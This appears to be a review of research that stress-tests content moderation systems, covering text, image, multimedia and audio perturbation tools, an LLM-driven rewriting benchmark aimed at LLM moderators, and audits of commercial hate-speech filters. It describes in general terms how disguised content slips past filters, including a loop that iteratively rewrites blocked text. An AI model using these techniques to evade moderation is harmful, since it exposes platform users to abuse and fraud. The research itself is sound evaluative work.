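| One character split into two | wave → vvave | 6 | 30.9–51.6 | 16.3–49.3 | 31.0–81.3 |
| Two characters merged | earn → eam | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added symbol | hello → hel#lo | 16 with next row | 9.2–57.1 | 0 | 0.4–2.2 |
| Added or repeated letter | hello → helllo | see above | 19.5–72.7 | 12.1–49.3 | 49.3–63.5 |
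| Letter hidden by a symbol | hello → h#llo | 9 | 10.7–50.8 | 19.8–47.2 | 47.9–58.1 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | weather → waether | 5 | 23.0–64.3 | 10.2–47.5 | 46.5–55.6 |
| Word in another language | hello → hola | 18 | 32.7–57.7 | 35.7–39.4 | 49.3–76.3 |
| Sound-alike | night → nite | 44 | 22.6–73.4 | 26.8–48.9 | 47.2–77.4 |
| Abbreviation | as soon as possible → ASAP | 19 | 32.1–83.9 | 22.7–52.2 | 48.6–82.5 |
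| Space inside a word | hello → hel lo | 8 | 8.3–68.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless sentence added | (before or after the message) | 3 | 41.7–50.0 | 8.5–42.4 | 0 |

### Choosing the words and the seeds

TextFooler queries the classifier to find out which words matter. MTTM instead picks 20 target words for each dataset in advance, using a statistic called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It gives a high score to words that are common in the text of interest but rare elsewhere. A simple version is

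score(w) = tf(w) × log₁₀(N ÷ n(w))

where tf(w) is how often word w occurs in the text of interest, N is the number of documents in a larger collection, and n(w) is how many of those documents contain w.

Suppose the collection has 1,000 documents. The word "umbrellas" occurs 40 times in a set of umbrella advertisements and appears in 10 of the 1,000 documents, so its score is 40 × log₁₀(1,000/10) = 80. The word "here" occurs 50 times in the advertisements but appears in half of all documents, so its score is only 50 × log₁₀(2), or about 15. A word found in every document scores zero, however often it occurs.

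Choosing words this way needs no queries to the filter, but it finds words typical of a dataset, which may not be the ones a particular filter relies on. MTTM alters every target word in a message, and altering only half of them found fewer errors. The number of errors also rose as the researchers lengthened the list of target words, levelling off at about 40 words. With the standard list of 20, some messages may have contained few target words or none.

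Each original message goes to the service first, and only those it flags become seeds. Perspective flagged 1,306 of 1,633 abusive messages but only 168 of 537 sexual ones. Of 1,515 abusive Chinese messages, Baidu flagged 985 and Huawei flagged 598. Wang and colleagues don't report the threshold at which they counted a Perspective score as a flag, so some seeds may have scored only just above it.

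### Do the altered messages still break the rules?

Two annotators rated 100 altered sentences for each relation on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism, or how likely real users were to make such a change. Agreement between the annotators was high, at 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

An average of 4.51 is compatible with some bad test cases. If every other rating was a 5, as many as 16% of the ratings could have been a 2. Wang and colleagues don't break the ratings down by relation, so one of the eleven relations could regularly have destroyed the meaning without lowering the average much.

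Abbreviation is the most questionable relation. People shorten familiar phrases, as in "ASAP", but MTTM shortens English target words to their first letters. A single-word target becomes one letter, and "Buy cheap u here" doesn't advertise anything, so a filter would be right to let it through. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but abbreviation has the highest rate in the table for each of the three services.

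### Reading the error finding rates

The abstract reports rates of "up to 83.9%, 51%, and 82.5%" for Google, Baidu and Huawei. Each figure is a maximum, reached with one relation on one kind of content. Baidu's should be slightly higher, since the results table includes a rate of 52.2%.

A platform would care more about the tricks people often use. Weighting each relation by its number of uses in the sample gives an average of about 61% for Perspective, 22% for Baidu and 60% for Huawei on abusive messages. This rough calculation treats added symbols and added letters as equally common. It also assumes that 121 messages from several sites and two languages represent the users of any one service, which is doubtful. But it suggests that a maximum can be far from a typical result, especially for Baidu.

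Combining a character-level change with a word-level one usually caused more errors than a single change. The researchers tried 24 such pairs, which beat the average single change in all ten columns of the results but beat the best single change in only three.

Comparing kinds of content by error finding rate is riskier, because the rate leaves out messages that the software missed before anyone altered them. Wang and colleagues conclude that Perspective handles pornography much better than abuse, because its rates for pornography are mostly lower. But it had already missed 69% of the unaltered sexual messages, compared with 20% of the abusive ones. If each seed message produced one test case, Perspective still caught about 24% of all the sexual messages after the sound-alike change and 21% of the abusive ones, so the supposed advantage nearly disappears.

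The same problem affects comparisons between services. On abusive messages with sound-alikes, Huawei's EFR was 77.4% and Baidu's was 26.8%, but this gap understates the difference between them. Huawei had also flagged fewer of the original messages, so it caught about 9% of the full set, compared with 48% for Baidu.

### Why some rates are almost zero

Baidu's and Huawei's systems caught nearly every message with an added symbol and every message with a space inside a word. The likely reason is text normalisation, the clean-up stage that Baidu's patent describes. A program that deletes "#" turns "hel#lo" back into "hello", so the classifier receives the original word.

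This kind of clean-up can't restore a hidden letter. Deleting the symbol from "h#llo" leaves "hllo". Baidu's error finding rate was 0% for added symbols and 19.8% to 47.2% for hidden letters, although both changes can use the same symbol. An extra letter is hard to remove because a simple rule can't identify which "l" in "helllo" doesn't belong.

Look-alikes in Chinese are also harder to clean up than the fancy lettering the patent covers. The characters 日 ("sun") and 曰 ("say") are nearly identical, but both are ordinary characters, so a program can't simply convert one into the other. It would need context to determine which one the writer meant.

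Spaces are easier to handle in Chinese. Chinese doesn't normally put spaces between words, so a filter can delete them all without losing much. In English, deleting every space would run the whole message together. Baidu and Huawei appear to have received only Chinese messages in these tests, while Perspective was tested on English. This could help explain why Perspective missed 68.2% of the abusive messages with split words.

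The evidence for normalisation is indirect, because a patent doesn't prove that the live service works as described, and Wang and colleagues cite no similar document for Huawei. Still, it is hard to think of another reason for both services to score exactly 0% on split words while missing so many other simple changes.

Huawei also caught every violation with a harmless sentence beside it, while Perspective missed 41.7% to 50.0%. The harmless words may have lowered Perspective's overall score. A length limit could also have played a part, but it probably explains few of the misses. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a long harmless opening could hide a violation, but MTTM adds only one sentence, either before or after the message.

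### Does MTTM beat general attacks?

Wang and colleagues also ran two general attacks, particle swarm (PSO) and BAE, on their BERT-based abuse detection model. PSO had an error finding rate of 65.0% and BAE had 47.8%. By comparison, they report rates above 85% for most of MTTM's relations.

For abuse detection, that table covers HateXplain, a public model based on BERT, and not the BERT-based model they trained themselves. The results for their own model are in a separate table, in the part of the paper on retraining, where they call it "our abuse detection model". The wording of the comparison matches their own model, but they never state explicitly which one PSO and BAE attacked.

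The choice makes a large difference. The table below covers eleven rows of results for each model, because the paper leaves out merged characters, which no system missed, and lists the two kinds of added character separately.

| | HateXplain | The researchers' own BERT model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of EFRs for single relations | 4.6–91.2% | 12.0–76.2% |
| Average EFR | 75.1% | 56.4% |
| Rows above 85% | 7 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
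| Rows above PSO's 65.0% | 9 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Rows above BAE's 47.8% | 10 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Two changes combined | 90.3% | 81.4% |

PSO and BAE probably attacked the researchers' own model. If so, the 85% claim compares results from two different classifiers. On the same classifier, a typical MTTM relation does better than BAE and worse than PSO.

MTTM is still much faster, and a tester can try every relation on each seed with about a dozen queries. The best single relation fooled the researchers' own model on 76.2% of seeds, so if every relation applied to the same seeds, trying them all would have fooled it on at least that share. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because PSO also makes many attempts at each text.

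PSO's rate may also include more false alarms, because PSO checks meaning only through its dictionary. But nobody rated the PSO and BAE texts in the MTTM experiment, so the share of real errors in their rates of 65.0% and 47.8% is unknown.

### OASIS: text inside pictures

For OASIS, Wang and colleagues derived 21 rules from the alterations in their sample of 240 pictures. Some rules change the lettering, such as its font or size. Others change the layout, for instance by setting the text in a circle, and the rest change the finished picture, for instance by blurring it. The tool takes a sentence that a service already flags, renders it as a picture and applies one rule.

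The researchers tested services from Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in March 2023. The table covers the six most common alterations and one rare one.

| Alteration | Share of the 240 pictures | EFR on commercial services |
|---|---|---|
| Scribbling over the text | 46.3% | 4–68% |
| Text running right to left | 14.9% | 2–98% |
| Blurring | 14.6% | 80–100% |
| Turning the picture | 7.9% | 0–100% |
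| Mirroring | 7.5% | 86–100% |
| Harmless pictures added | 5.4% | 0–100% |
| Turning each letter separately | 0.4% | 24–100% |

Scribbling, by far the most common alteration, was one of the least effective in the tests. Turning letters one by one was far more effective, but that rule comes from a single picture, as do six others. Google's average EFR for abuse is 56% if all 21 rules count equally, but about 35% if they are weighted by how often they occurred in the sample.

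Every rate in the results is an even number, which suggests that each comes from 50 pictures. If so, rates near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The larger differences are still clear. Baidu missed every rotated picture in all three categories, while Google missed none in the two it was tested on, so Baidu's service probably had a specific fault in reading text at an angle.

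OASIS compares a service's verdict on typed text with its verdict on an altered picture of the same text, but it doesn't include an unaltered picture. A service that couldn't read text in pictures at all would therefore fail every test. That doesn't seem to have happened, because for each service and category at least one rule had an error rate of 8% or less, which suggests that the services could read most of the words when the alteration was mild.

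People rated 210 of the pictures, giving them an average of 4.46 for toxicity and 4.05 for realism. Some rules are harder to defend than those averages suggest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mirrored text is hard to read and that a reader may need to flip the picture back. Perhaps a moderation system should catch it anyway, since many readers may have software that can flip a picture, but that is a tougher standard than recognising what any reader sees at once. The researchers also describe users rotating pictures by 90 or 180 degrees, but their test rotates them by 45.

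### DUO: a message split between media

The relations in MTTM and OASIS hide words that would break a rule on their own. *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a system can combine two parts of a message. On the forum that bans umbrella advertisements, a photograph of an umbrella and a phone number are each harmless, but the photograph with the number beneath it is an advertisement.

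Their tool, DUO, makes such cases as follows:

1. It fills a short template with a pair of keywords. The one for advertisements is "A: B", where A is a product and B is a way to contact the seller. There is one template each for advertisements, hate speech and pornography.
2. It sends the complete sentence to a text filter and keeps the pair only if the filter flags it.
3. It turns one or both keywords into another medium, using an image search for pictures and a speech program for sound.
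4. It joins the parts into a picture or video in which A comes before B, so that people can follow the meaning. In pictures, it also keeps the text from covering the main object.
5. It sends the result to the picture or video filter and records an error if the filter lets it through.

The template determines the right answer, much as in HateCheck. The method's third step has a weakness, because the picture can change the tone. Wang and colleagues mention that the image search sometimes returned a lovely cartoon, which made the result less offensive.

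Unlike the other three tools, DUO also has no study of what users do. The keywords come from real messages, but the researchers devised the splitting themselves. They later asked crowd workers whether internet users would make such pictures and videos, and the answers averaged 3.96 out of 5 for English and 4.15 for Chinese. Toxicity ratings averaged 4.19 for English and 4.29 for Chinese.

Error finding rates on the commercial services ranged from 33.1% (Alibaba, pornography) to 99.8% (Baidu, advertisements) for pictures, and from 0% to 100% for videos. Tencent missed every video in the two categories tested, regardless of which medium carried the message.

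As a check, the researchers also presented each complete sentence in a single medium. The video services caught 94.7% on average when the sentence appeared on screen as text, and 84.2% when a synthetic voice read it aloud. Since the services recognised most of the sentences this way, splitting them across media caused many of the failures.

Baidu's service missed 10.5% of the videos when DUO split sexual messages between speech and written text, but 91.6% when DUO split them between speech and a picture. One explanation, which Wang and colleagues didn't test, is that the service converts speech to text and checks it together with the written text, but checks pictures separately.

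Baidu's results for advertisements are harder to interpret. The service missed almost every picture but only 0% to 7.6% of the videos. It may analyze videos better, or it may flag almost any video that shows contact details. Testing it on a few harmless videos with phone numbers would have helped show which explanation is right.

The papers on OASIS and DUO both report that the five services they tested caught 97.8% of 150 ordinary harmful pictures from the internet. However, one paper's list of services includes Microsoft where the other's includes Amazon, and some of the services don't offer every kind of detection. At least one of the figures may therefore not describe the services in its own paper.

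### MTAM: altered speech

Audio moderation usually begins by converting speech to text, so a change to the sound can make the system fail before the classifier receives any text. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines 14 metamorphic relations. Five make basic changes to the sound, such as to its speed, pitch or volume. Seven combine basic changes into effects such as echo. The last two change the speech itself by replacing words with sound-alikes or adding pauses and repetitions that resemble a stutter.

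One of the combined effects is ring modulation, which multiplies the sound by a regular wave:

y(t) = x(t) × sin(2πft)

Here x is the original sound, y is the altered sound, t is time, and f is the frequency of the wave that x is multiplied by. Multiplying a pure 300-hertz tone by a 50-hertz wave produces two tones, at 250 and 350 hertz. Doing the same to speech makes the voice sound metallic.

The relations come partly from earlier research and partly from 2,000 clips, of which 1,603 passed the annotators' checks. Wang and colleagues say in one place that the clips came from real users and in another that they include text messages read by a speech program. They don't report how often each alteration occurred either, so nobody can weight these results by frequency as with MTTM and OASIS.

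A text-to-speech program read out 100 sentences in each category, and between 33 and 99 of them became seeds, depending on the service. The abstract gives MTAM's error finding rates on five commercial services as "up to" 16.7% to 51.1%, but elsewhere the paper calls the same figures averages. The detailed results support reading them as averages.

| Service | Figure in the abstract | Lowest and highest rate in the detailed results |
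|---|---|---|
| Gladia | 38.6% | 0–96.7% |
| Assembly AI | 18.3% | 0–75.8% |
| Baidu | 35.1% | 1.2–100% |
| Nextdata | 16.7% | 0–96.9% |
| Tencent | 51.1% | 0–100% |

Ring modulation was the most effective change, getting between 44.2% and 100% of the clips past the services. Compression, which evens out loud and quiet passages, never got more than 9.3% past. Other changes exposed a problem in one service, Baidu. Distortion got 97.9% to 100% of the clips past Baidu but at most 23.1% past any other service. Baidu also missed 50.6% of the insults when the sound was only shifted towards one ear, which hardly affects what a listener hears.

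Three annotators rated 2,000 of the altered clips, with averages of 4.91 for toxicity, 4.29 for how recognisable the speech was and 4.07 for realism. The most damaging effects are also the most likely to make speech hard to follow, and a moderation system may do little harm by missing a clip that people can't understand either. Separate ratings for ring modulation would therefore have been more useful than an average over every relation.

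MTAM also did better than two black-box attacks on research models, with an EFR of 57.2% in English compared with 35.0% and 10.5%. The researchers stopped both attacks after ten rounds, which is very few for methods that learn by trial and error. Two white-box attacks did better than MTAM, at 79.1% and 90.5%, but a tester can't use them on a commercial service.

### What all four tools leave out

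None of the four papers measures over-moderation in the commercial services, because all their seeds are violations. This omission matters most for the defence that worked best against MTTM. Suppose a forum bans advertisements for carpets and its filter deletes spaces before checking a word list. The filter will catch "car pet" and get a perfect score on MTTM's split-word tests, but it may also flag an innocent question about removing "car pet hair".

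The tools cover English and Chinese, but mostly test each service in only one of them. In MTTM, Perspective received English messages, while Baidu and Huawei apparently received Chinese ones. Differences between those services' results could come from the language, the dataset or how the relation was implemented as much as from the quality of the filter. For example, replacing a letter in an English word with a look-alike Greek letter is a different test from replacing a Chinese character with a look-alike character.

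The relations are also based on small samples. Only three messages support MTTM's rule about adding harmless sentences. A trick that one user in a thousand relies on could easily be missing from all 121 messages. The original datasets may also lack messages that platforms removed before collection, so they could over-represent tricks that worked. Wang led all four projects, and the later tools reuse much of MTTM's method, so agreement among the four isn't independent confirmation.

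Google changed Perspective's model without keeping earlier versions available, so scores from different dates aren't comparable. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which rescoring the same prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to repeat MTTM's tests on it.

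## How do current moderation systems hold up under test?

Most of the MTTM, OASIS and DUO results on commercial services date from 2023, and the services have changed since. Newer tests cover pictures, disguised Chinese text and English hate speech. Only the hate speech tests also measure how often a system flags harmless messages.

### Seven simple changes to pictures

In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues tested three commercial image moderation services: Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud SafeSearch and OpenAI's moderation model. They sent about 600,000 queries and altered images in seven ways that require no knowledge of the target. Three of the changes are fixed: turning an image grey, inverting its colours, and swapping its red, green and blue channels. The other four, two kinds of blur and two kinds of random noise, vary in strength.

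All three services received the same 1,000 pornographic pictures. Amazon flagged 962, Google 985 and OpenAI 912, and the flagged pictures became the seeds. The table shows the percentage of seeds that passed after each fixed change.

| Change | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 1.77 | 1.12 | 4.17 |
| Inverted colours | 43.97 | 6.29 | 8.11 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12 | 0.81 | 1.32 |

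The researchers counted any label from Amazon as a flag, so the service must have returned no label for 423 of the pictures with inverted colours. A platform could catch all 423 by also checking the negative of every upload, because inverting a picture twice restores it exactly. This would require a second query for each upload and probably produce some extra wrongful flags.

Google and OpenAI have similar rates in the table, but these rates exclude pictures that each service missed before inversion. If those pictures would still pass after inversion, Google misses 77 of the 1,000 pictures in total and OpenAI misses 162.

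Alecci and colleagues conclude that services built on large general-purpose models are not reliable enough to use alone. That seems right, but we can't tell from the test whether such models are more robust than older classifiers. OpenAI says in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that its service is based on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, while Amazon and Google don't disclose enough about theirs for a comparison.

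### Limiting blur and noise

Enough blur or noise will make any picture unrecognisable, so a fair test needs a limit. Alecci and colleagues used a measure called MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity), which compares the brightness, contrast and patterns of two pictures at several levels of detail. Identical pictures score 1. For each picture, the researchers took the strongest tested version that satisfied

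MS-SSIM(x, T(x, ε)) ≥ τ

where x is the original, T(x, ε) is the picture after a change of strength ε, and τ is the limit. This makes it possible to compare changes whose strengths have different units, such as the radius of a blur and the share of pixels replaced by noise.

With the limit τ at 0.6, random black and white specks got 45.53% of the flagged pictures past Amazon, 31.68% past Google and 30.37% past OpenAI. A looser limit let more pictures through. The researchers don't report having people rate the altered pictures, so it is unclear how recognisable a picture scoring 0.6 is.

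MS-SSIM also doesn't measure whether people can understand a picture. A negative should score very low because it swaps light and dark throughout, yet a viewer can usually tell what it shows. The researchers set no similarity limit for the three fixed changes.

Another experiment searched for the weakest change that would get each picture past OpenAI's moderation system. At high enough strength, one kind of noise got all 912 pictures through and the other got 99.56% through. But the experiment didn't limit how much a picture could differ from the original, so some may have become unrecognisable, and the system would have been right to let those through.

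### Which kinds of harmful picture get through?

The researchers also tested OpenAI's service on two other datasets. The service flagged 704 of 3,010 pictures from the sexual, violent and self-harm categories of UnsafeBench, and 1,337 of 11,605 pictures from Hateful Memes, a collection of pictures with text on them. The table gives the percentage of flagged pictures that passed after each change.

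| Change | Pornographic pictures | UnsafeBench | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 4.17 | 16.34 | 13.61 |
| Inverted colours | 8.11 | 34.66 | 21.47 |
| Swapped colour channels | 1.32 | 16.90 | 14.14 |

The higher rates for the last two datasets may partly reflect borderline seeds, since the service may have given the pornographic pictures higher confidence scores. The seeds' original scores would help settle this, but Alecci and colleagues don't report them.

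Within UnsafeBench, self-harm pictures got past the service most often, followed by sexual ones. For most similarity limits, violent pictures got past least often. The researchers don't say how many of the 704 seeds showed self-harm, so this ranking could depend on a small number of pictures.

The Hateful Memes results are weak evidence of how well the service detects hate speech. According to OpenAI's documentation, as Alecci and colleagues describe it, the service checks text, but not images, for hate and harassment, so it must have flagged these memes for something else, such as sexual content or violence. The researchers left UnsafeBench's hate category out of their test for this reason but kept the memes.

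### Rewriting text after each verdict

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a test that uses language models to imitate people who reword a blocked message and try again. Its seeds are 5,002 Chinese texts from shopping, social media and local-service platforms, in five categories: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that directs people elsewhere. The seeds are harder to catch than typical violations because their writers had disguised them, and the platforms' filters had let them through before users reported them.

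The researchers sorted the texts into 229 clusters with similar meanings and disguises. Each cluster gets one shared rewriting strategy, which the program tries to improve over 12 rounds:

1. A language model rewrites every text in the cluster according to the current strategy.
2. The moderator under test blocks or passes each rewrite and gives a short reason.
3. A language model compares each rewrite with its original and rates from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning has survived.
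4. A language model reads the verdicts, reasons and ratings and proposes a new strategy. The program keeps it only if it raises the cluster's average score.

The same model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, does all the work except moderation. A rewrite counts as a success if the moderator passes it and

(s − 1) ÷ 4 ≥ 0.5

where s is the rating for surviving meaning, so a rating of 3 is enough. The final score is the share of all texts with a successful rewrite.

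The thirteen moderators are language models that the researchers instructed to apply a content policy, so the results don't directly measure commercial moderation services. The table covers the seven leading models. The first column gives the percentage of original texts each model missed, and the other columns give its scores after 12 rounds.

| Model | Missed before rewriting | After 12 rounds | Abuse | Pornography | Gambling and fraud |
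|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 73.1 | 46.8 | 78.9 | 97.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 73.2 | 57.4 | 85.2 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 73.0 | 48.3 | 94.3 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5 | 82.8 | 62.2 | 93.2 | 92.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6 | 85.4 | 73.1 | 94.8 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 86.2 | 71.1 | 96.7 | 95.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3 | 88.8 | 78.6 | 98.5 | 90.5 |
| Average | 38.4 | 80.3 | 62.5 | 91.7 | 89.8 |

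Six smaller open models, three of them fine-tuned for moderation, averaged 91.2%.

Before any rewriting, the leading models caught an average of 61.6% of texts that had all got past a platform's own filter, which is a fairly good result. The score of 80.3% includes the 38.4% of texts that the models missed from the start, so it is not an attack success rate in the usual sense. Even if all of those still got past the models after rewriting, so did at least 68% of the texts that the models had first caught (41.9 of every 61.6).

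Rewriting sharply reduced detection in some clusters. In one cluster of texts that directed readers to social media contacts, the seven models caught every original, but an average of 94.2% of the texts got through after rewriting. Abuse was the hardest category to get past each of the seven models, perhaps because an insult has to stay recognisable as one, while an advertisement only has to pass on a contact detail.

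The first column covers the original texts, so the increase between the columns combines the effect of rewriting a text at all with the effect of improving the strategy over 12 rounds, and the comparison can't separate the two. Jian and colleagues report that success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off.

### How far to trust the 80.3%

The result depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, replacing DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with the smaller Qwen3-32B lowered the score from 73.0% to 39.9%. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the texts without any rewriting, so the 12 rounds with Qwen added only 2.8 percentage points. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the score was only 12.3%, mostly because GPT-5.5 refused, gave warnings or wrote harmless versions. Each replacement model also judged whether the meaning had survived, so stricter judging could explain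 part of both drops.

Jian and colleagues also took 1,000 finished rewrites aimed at one model and tested them on another, which missed between 48.7% and 55.4% of them. The researchers take this as evidence that the models share weaknesses, but the second model would have missed about a third of the original texts anyway, so the rewriting raised the miss rate by only about 14 to 21 percentage points.

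To check the automatic ratings, people read 438 rewrites that had got past a moderator. They found that the harmful meaning had survived in 228 of the 272 rewrites that the program counted as readable (84%) and in 128 of the 166 that it rejected (77%). The automatic ratings therefore barely separated rewrites that kept the harmful meaning from those that lost it.

The numbers don't support Jian and colleagues' claim that their average score of 80.3% is a conservative lower bound. They call it that because the judge rejected so many readable rewrites. If the same percentages apply to the seven leading models, 84% of the counted successes are real, which gives a score of 67%. The other 19.7% of rewrites could add at most 15 points, and only if they had all got past the moderator. The true average would then lie between 67% and about 83%, which puts the reported score near the top of the range.

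The standard for "readable" is also lenient, because the judge sees the original beside the rewrite and can recognise a disguise that would puzzle someone who came across the post on its own. It would be better to show people only the rewrite and ask them what it means.

The results also depend on the moderators' instructions, which are to pass a text when the evidence is insufficient, in order to protect ordinary users. Stricter instructions would probably catch more rewrites but also block more harmless posts, and the test includes no harmless posts to measure this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the table doesn't show how their best models would do now. It does show that some models that handled most of the original texts failed on most of the rewrites, which a test with fixed texts would have missed.

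### What Twitch's filter catches

Twitch, a live-streaming platform, gives streamers a tool called AutoMod that holds back suspicious chat messages. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested it between December 2024 and January 2025. They set the filters for discrimination and slurs to maximum and had programs post over 107,000 messages from four datasets of hateful and harmless text on streams that only they could see.

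| Dataset | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (social media posts) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool a detector) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly without slurs) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (real posts, indirect hate) | 6% | 3% |
| Overall | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, a dataset from Vidgen and colleagues, AutoMod flagged hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so it did no better than chance. Many entries are pairs with nearly the same wording but opposite labels, so offensive words do not reliably indicate which messages are hateful.

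Other experiments also suggest that AutoMod depends on particular words. Shukla and colleagues took 110 slur-free hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the group names with slurs. AutoMod then caught all 110. In another test, small changes to spelling or spacing cut its detection of offensive phrases from 100% to as little as 4%, although it still recognised most altered versions of a few very common slurs.

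Relying on words also causes over-moderation. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering context when the intent is clear. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases that are not slurs and had GPT-4o use them in harmless statements, such as educational ones. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the statements at a medium setting and 98.5% at the maximum. The researchers chose the phrases for being sensitive, so these rates don't apply to ordinary chat.

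Even the overall rate of 16% could mislead. If 27 of every 1,000 chat messages broke the rules, the same share as in the random sample from Bluesky, AutoMod would correctly flag about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 156 harmless messages. Real chat is probably much easier to moderate, because many of the harmless texts in these datasets resemble hate speech and most harmless chat messages don't. On Bluesky, Singh and colleagues found that 83.7% of the moderation service's flags were correct.

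Shukla and colleagues didn't turn on AutoMod's separate profanity filter, which might have caught some of the missed messages. Still, seven open language models given only Twitch's guidelines reached F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.79 in a comparison where AutoMod scored 0.34. These scores don't measure whether such models are fast and cheap enough for live chat.

### Five commercial text services

The audit *Lost in Moderation* by Hartmann and colleagues compared five services on four datasets, using about five million queries between March and August 2024. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of harmless texts the service wrongly flagged, and the second is the percentage of hateful texts it missed.

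| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 7.5 / 8.1 |
| Google | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 58.4 / 1.8 |
| Microsoft | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 20.4 / 28.1 |
| OpenAI | 5.6 / 33.2 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 17.1 / 25.6 |
| Perspective | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 3.3 / 20.9 |

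Most of the five services missed far more hate in ToxiGen and SBIC than in HateXplain and Civil Comments, which are more explicit. ToxiGen and SBIC contain much implicit hate, which uses stereotypes or hints instead of slurs. All five services also wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless texts in HateXplain.

The table's 33.2% miss rate for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen is probably too low. Half the texts in the sample are hateful, so missing 33.2% of those and wrongly flagging 5.6% of the harmless ones would make the service 80.6% accurate. Hartmann and colleagues report an accuracy of 70.3%, which would mean that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts. Their F1 score also fits the higher miss rate. If that rate is correct, OpenAI's and Amazon's services were about equally accurate on ToxiGen.

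Part of the problem is where the threshold is set. Perspective scores a randomly chosen hateful ToxiGen text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. It therefore separates the two fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts. Hartmann and colleagues criticise most of the companies for giving customers little guidance on choosing a threshold.

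ToxiGen's texts are machine-written. Shen and colleagues found that detectors perform worse on hate speech from newer language models, so a similar dataset made with a newer model might be even harder for them.

### Why harmless text gets flagged

To see whether the name of a group affects the score, Hartmann and colleagues changed only that name and compared

score difference = score with the majority group − score with the minority group

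In neutral sentences, this metamorphic relation requires a difference close to zero. They used 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain.

On average, the word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 compared with its majority counterpart, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Names for Latin American people usually scored slightly lower than their majority counterparts. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

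A likely cause is the models' training data. In HateXplain, people had labelled 85% of the sentences containing these neutral group names as hate speech, so a model trained on similar data could learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate. In one extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Only 200 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

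The researchers then read a sample of errors by each service. In 6% of Perspective's wrongful flags and 27% of Microsoft's, the sentence was neutral and only the group's name had raised the score. Replies that challenged hate speech made up between 6% and 9% of each service's wrongful flags. Unusual spelling accounted for at most 3% of the missed hate speech. This figure doesn't contradict the tests that alter spelling, because these datasets mostly contain texts whose writers weren't trying to get past a filter. But it suggests that better handling of misspellings would catch little of the hate speech these services ordinarily miss.

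Some of the supposed errors were labelling mistakes. The researchers judged that 13% of the sampled texts Perspective had supposedly flagged wrongly were in fact hateful, and they were unsure about another 11%. For OpenAI, the figures were 10% and 13%. They considered 7% to 12% of the supposed misses harmless, depending on the service. The error rates in the table are therefore probably somewhat too high.

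Both the Twitch test and *Lost in Moderation* cover only English. *Toxic Bias* reports that Perspective rates German text as significantly more toxic than text in other languages, which would lead to more wrongful flags at a fixed threshold. Perspective can also score non-English text too low. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites a case in which it scored a Hindi insult at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

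Over-moderation of AI-generated text has received less attention than missed violations, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). It mentions an audit in which OpenAI's moderation system treated television violence more strictly than age ratings would suggest. The system flagged a substantial share of the audit's 3,309 GPT-written plot summaries, which covered 100 popular American shows.

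### Why the results are hard to repeat

A company can change its service between two tests without telling anyone, and Jigsaw kept no public list of its changes to Perspective. One update cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The update also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark, although the models' outputs hadn't changed.

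Many researchers depended on this service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* surveys 241 papers that used or studied it. In 83, researchers tested Perspective as a detector. In another 140, they used it as a measuring tool to evaluate language models (61 papers), study online discussions (50) or filter training data (29). The remaining 18 were critiques.

Nobody will be able to repeat those measurements after Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says there is less demand now for a separate tool of this kind, and it offers no help with moving to another service. It stopped taking requests for access or higher query limits after February 2026, so new testers have little chance to repeat earlier work before the service closes.

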